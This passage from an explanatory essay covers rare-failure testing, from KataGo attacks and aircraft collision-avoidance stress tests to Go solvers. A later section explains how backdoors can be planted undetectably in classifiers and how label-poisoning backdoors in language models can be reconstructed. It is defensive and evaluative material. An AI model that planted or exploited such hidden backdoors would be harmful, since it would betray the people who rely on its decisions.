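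Its estimates were centred closer to the truth than those of the recombination method, which were usually too high, especially for the rarest tokens. But its estimates were also more scattered, and some were far too low. The researchers traced several of the worst underestimates to the fitted distribution, which didn't match the extremes of the real activations. Which method is better depends on how much each kind of error matters. When Parulekar and Liu penalised underestimates much more than overestimates, the recombination method did better. Somebody deciding whether a catastrophic failure is rare enough to accept might reasonably prefer it for that reason.

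The Alignment Research Center (ARC), where Wu and Hilton did their work, has since aimed to do without samples. ARC's *Competing with sampling* describes the goal as outperforming random sampling in understanding a network's outputs. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) achieved this for a simple kind of network with random weights in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. Their algorithm approximates the distribution of each layer's activations from the weights and the distribution in the previous layer.

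On networks with four hidden layers, the algorithm used about as much computation as 5,695 random samples, which are too few to estimate probabilities well below 1 in 5,695. The algorithm's typical error was under 30% for probabilities a hundred times smaller than that, and it kept its advantage over sampling until they were nearly 10,000 times smaller. However, the guarantees hold only for untrained networks. Training gives the weights a structure that the calculation ignores, and the researchers expect that accounting for it will require information about the training process. They conjecture that a method of this kind could in principle estimate how often one chess network beats another without playing any games. Nobody has come close to doing this for a program like KataGo.

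### Testing cars and aircraft

Fatal car crashes are an example of failures too rare to sample. In the United States, a little more than one person dies per 100 million miles driven. By the 3/n bound, automated cars would have to drive about 300 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher than one per 100 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would take almost 14 years to cover that distance. If automated cars caused 20% fewer deaths than human drivers, they would need to drive roughly 5 billion miles before the difference was statistically clear. Over that distance, they would cause about 43 deaths and human drivers about 54.

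Large fleets can eventually drive such distances. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, passed 100 million driverless miles in 2025. It compares its cars with human drivers mostly on more frequent events, such as crashes that cause an injury or set off an airbag, because these comparisons need far fewer miles. Drawing conclusions about deaths from them requires assuming that a car that causes fewer injuries also causes fewer deaths, although the two may have different causes. Miles driven before a software update are also weaker evidence about the car after it. Road tests reveal a dangerous fault only by exposing people to it, so developers also test in simulation and on closed tracks.

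Adaptive stress testing searches a simulator for failures that are likely to happen. The system under test behaves as usual while a reinforcement learning algorithm chooses the random events around it, such as sensor errors. The algorithm receives a large penalty if a run ends without a failure. Otherwise its reward is the sum of the logarithms of the events' probabilities, which is highest for the most probable sequence of events. Suppose one crash requires three events that each have a probability of 0.1, and another requires a single event with a probability of 0.00001. The sums are −6.9 and −11.5, so the first crash earns the higher reward.

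Researchers used the method on ACAS X, a system that tells pilots how to avoid each other when their aircraft come too close. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) defines a failure as two aircraft passing within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally. The simulator models sensors, aircraft and pilots in such detail that it would be hard to control every part, so the algorithm chooses only the seeds for the simulator's random number generators.

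*Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) describes tests of ACAS X prototypes done while the US Federal Aviation Administration was developing the system. The researchers searched encounters involving two or three aircraft for the most likely near-collisions, analysed the ones they found, and reported them to the developers. They also compared ACAS X with the older system it was meant to replace. Some encounters may be impossible for any system to resolve, so an encounter that only the new system handles badly is a better reason to change the design.

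ACAS X became the next international standard even though the search had found near-collisions. What mattered was how likely they were, and the search gives only a lower bound on that, which is the probability of one sequence of events that ends in a near-collision. The total probability could be much higher if many other sequences, each a little less likely, also end in one. Estimating the total would require a method such as importance sampling.

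Errors in the simulator also carry over into every such estimate. Suppose a near-collision happens only if both pilots respond late, and each pilot is late 1% of the time. If the simulator models the delays as independent, the estimated probability will be about 1 in 10,000. But if bad weather or a busy radio channel tends to delay both pilots, so that the second is late half the time when the first is, the real probability is 1 in 200. Simulating more flights would reduce the sampling error but would not correct this mistake.

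Errors in a simulator are easier to correct when they produce false alarms than when they hide real failures. A developer can replay a simulated crash on a test track or in a more detailed simulator, and discard it if it depends on something impossible. But a search can't find a failure caused by something the simulator leaves out, such as an unusual reflection that confuses a real camera. Incidents on the road are therefore useful even when there are too few to give a reliable crash rate, because a developer can check whether the simulator reproduces them. Go doesn't have this problem, because the test game has the same rules as the real one.

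### What exact solvers can settle

The rules of Go also make proof possible in some positions. In *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers*, Shih, Wu and colleagues (2025) examine programs that prove whether a group of stones can be made permanently safe. They used 106 problems from a well-known book by the professional Cho Chikun, set on a full-size board. With five minutes per problem, the better of their two solvers proved the answer to 83. An earlier method had solved 11.

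A proof must give a successful answer to everything the opponent could try. The solvers make this manageable by finding a relevance zone. The opponent's moves outside this part of the board can't affect the result. Once a solver has proved that White's stones live, the proof holds for every board with the same stones inside the zone. It sets a true upper bound on what an opponent can achieve there, and it covers far more boards than anyone could test one by one.

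A neural network guides the search, but its mistakes usually only slow the search down. In one problem, the network's estimates for the first two moves were badly wrong, and the solver still found a proof. The solver also found a correct first move that the book, which gives a single answer, doesn't list. In another problem, the solver proved that a group could live with a move the book treats as a failure because it secures less territory. The book and the solver are both right, because the solver only had to keep the stones alive.

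That difference also limits what the solvers' results show about winning. A player may do better to give up a group and take territory elsewhere, so proving that a group can live doesn't show that saving it is the best move. The 23 problems that the solver didn't finish in five minutes remain undecided, and running out of time is no evidence that those groups die. Searches of about 200,000 positions can solve a corner of the board, but not the whole game.

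A solver could still provide correct answers for checking a stronger program. It would be useful to test KataGo on loops that a solver had proved safe or doomed. Proving the status of the largest loops would probably be difficult, because the relevance zone might cover much of the board. Even if KataGo judged every loop in the test correctly, it might still misjudge others.

### Faults designed to stay hidden

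No practical search can find certain faults, whatever tools the tester has. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company secretly plants a backdoor, which lets anyone with a secret key change the classifier's decision by slightly altering an application. The paper proves two main results about whether the bank could detect the backdoor.

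If one-way functions exist, then for every training method there is a backdoor that no efficient tester can detect just by running the classifier. A one-way function is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse, and nearly all of modern cryptography relies on the assumption that they exist. A tester is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. Without the backdoor's secret key, it is infeasible to find even one input on which the altered classifier differs from the original. Seeing examples of inputs altered to trigger the backdoor doesn't help anyone without the key make new ones.

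The other result holds even if the tester can read every weight, but it covers a much narrower class of systems. It applies to random Fourier features, a training method that produces a network with a single hidden layer whose weights are random. Like much of post-quantum cryptography, the result assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard in the worst case. Under that assumption, for any data distribution, someone who controls the random numbers used in training can plant a backdoor such that no efficient algorithm can tell the finished network from an honestly trained one, even with access to the training data. Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar result for another simple network. They leave open whether such a backdoor would survive the further training that deep networks normally go through.

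These theorems rule out a general certificate of safety based on inspecting a finished system. An efficient test that approved honestly trained networks with no exploitable inputs would also have to approve the backdoored ones, since rejecting them would be a way of detecting them. A buyer can still reduce the risk without finding a backdoor, by supervising the training, supplying the random numbers, or averaging the classifier's answers over slightly altered copies of each input.

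The theorems don't necessarily apply to faults that arise by accident. The proofs depend on somebody choosing a secret and building the fault around it, which doesn't happen in ordinary training. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that anyone can potentially exploit a naturally occurring weakness, whereas their backdoors work only for people with the key. Amateurs learned to exploit KataGo's error with loops, for example. But the theorems don't show that accidental faults are easy to find either. For years, nobody is known to have exploited the loop error, although no one had tried to hide it.

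The way a fault gets into a system can also limit how well it is hidden. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attackers who can plant a backdoor only through the labels of training examples. These attackers need the training process to learn which inputs should trigger the bad behaviour. A defender who has the model's weights, and as many labelled examples as the attacker used, can run the same process and learn the same rule. The attacker therefore could not plant a rule that was too complicated for the defender to learn. In experiments on four language models, attacks that worked could also be reconstructed, and when the rule was too hard to learn, both the attack and the reconstruction stayed at chance level.

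Kaneko's result assumes that the defender already has examples of inputs that trigger the backdoor. It doesn't show how to find the first one, or how to tell whether a backdoor exists. Finding new attacks on KataGo also took far more computation than training against them, although KataGo's weakness did not come from false labels.

### What a report should state

A statement that testers "found no failures" is hard to interpret without knowing what they could have found. A report should describe the search method, including its starting point and the inputs it could reach. If an estimate comes from a simulator or a sample of queries, the report should also give the assumed distribution and any checks of that distribution against real use.

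A report of a search that found nothing should state what access the testers had, because a failed search with only a chat window doesn't rule out an attack by someone who can run the network on any input. Angell and colleagues' method, for example, needs the weights. The report should also state how much compute the testers used. If an adversary makes no progress in 200 days of training on one graphics processor, that is weak evidence about an attacker who can use 2,000 days.

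Testers who find failures should report the attack that took the fewest resources and list all of those resources, including any used to produce an earlier adversary that the attack started from. The average across attacks is less useful because an attacker needs only one that works. Testers should also report whether people can copy the attack by hand, because attackers then don't need the resources to train an adversary.

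Testers should report whether they ran a new search after each repair or only reran the old attacks. Testing the search on a system with a known fault also helps, because a search that can't find that fault gives little evidence that others are absent.

The published results on KataGo's May 2024 network would fill in such a report as follows.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Search method | An opponent trained by reinforcement learning, starting from one that had beaten an earlier network |
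| Access | Grey-box: the attackers could run KataGo's network on any position |
| Compute | 293 days on one graphics processor, or 3,671 including all earlier stages |
| Failure found | KataGo lost 75% of games with 4,096 visits and 56% with 65,536 |
| Cheapest known attack | A strong amateur who had studied the method won by hand on his third attempt, against 4,096 visits |
| New search after the last repair | Yes, three months after the developers added the previous attacks to the training |

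For the transformer networks that KataGo uses now, almost every entry would be blank.
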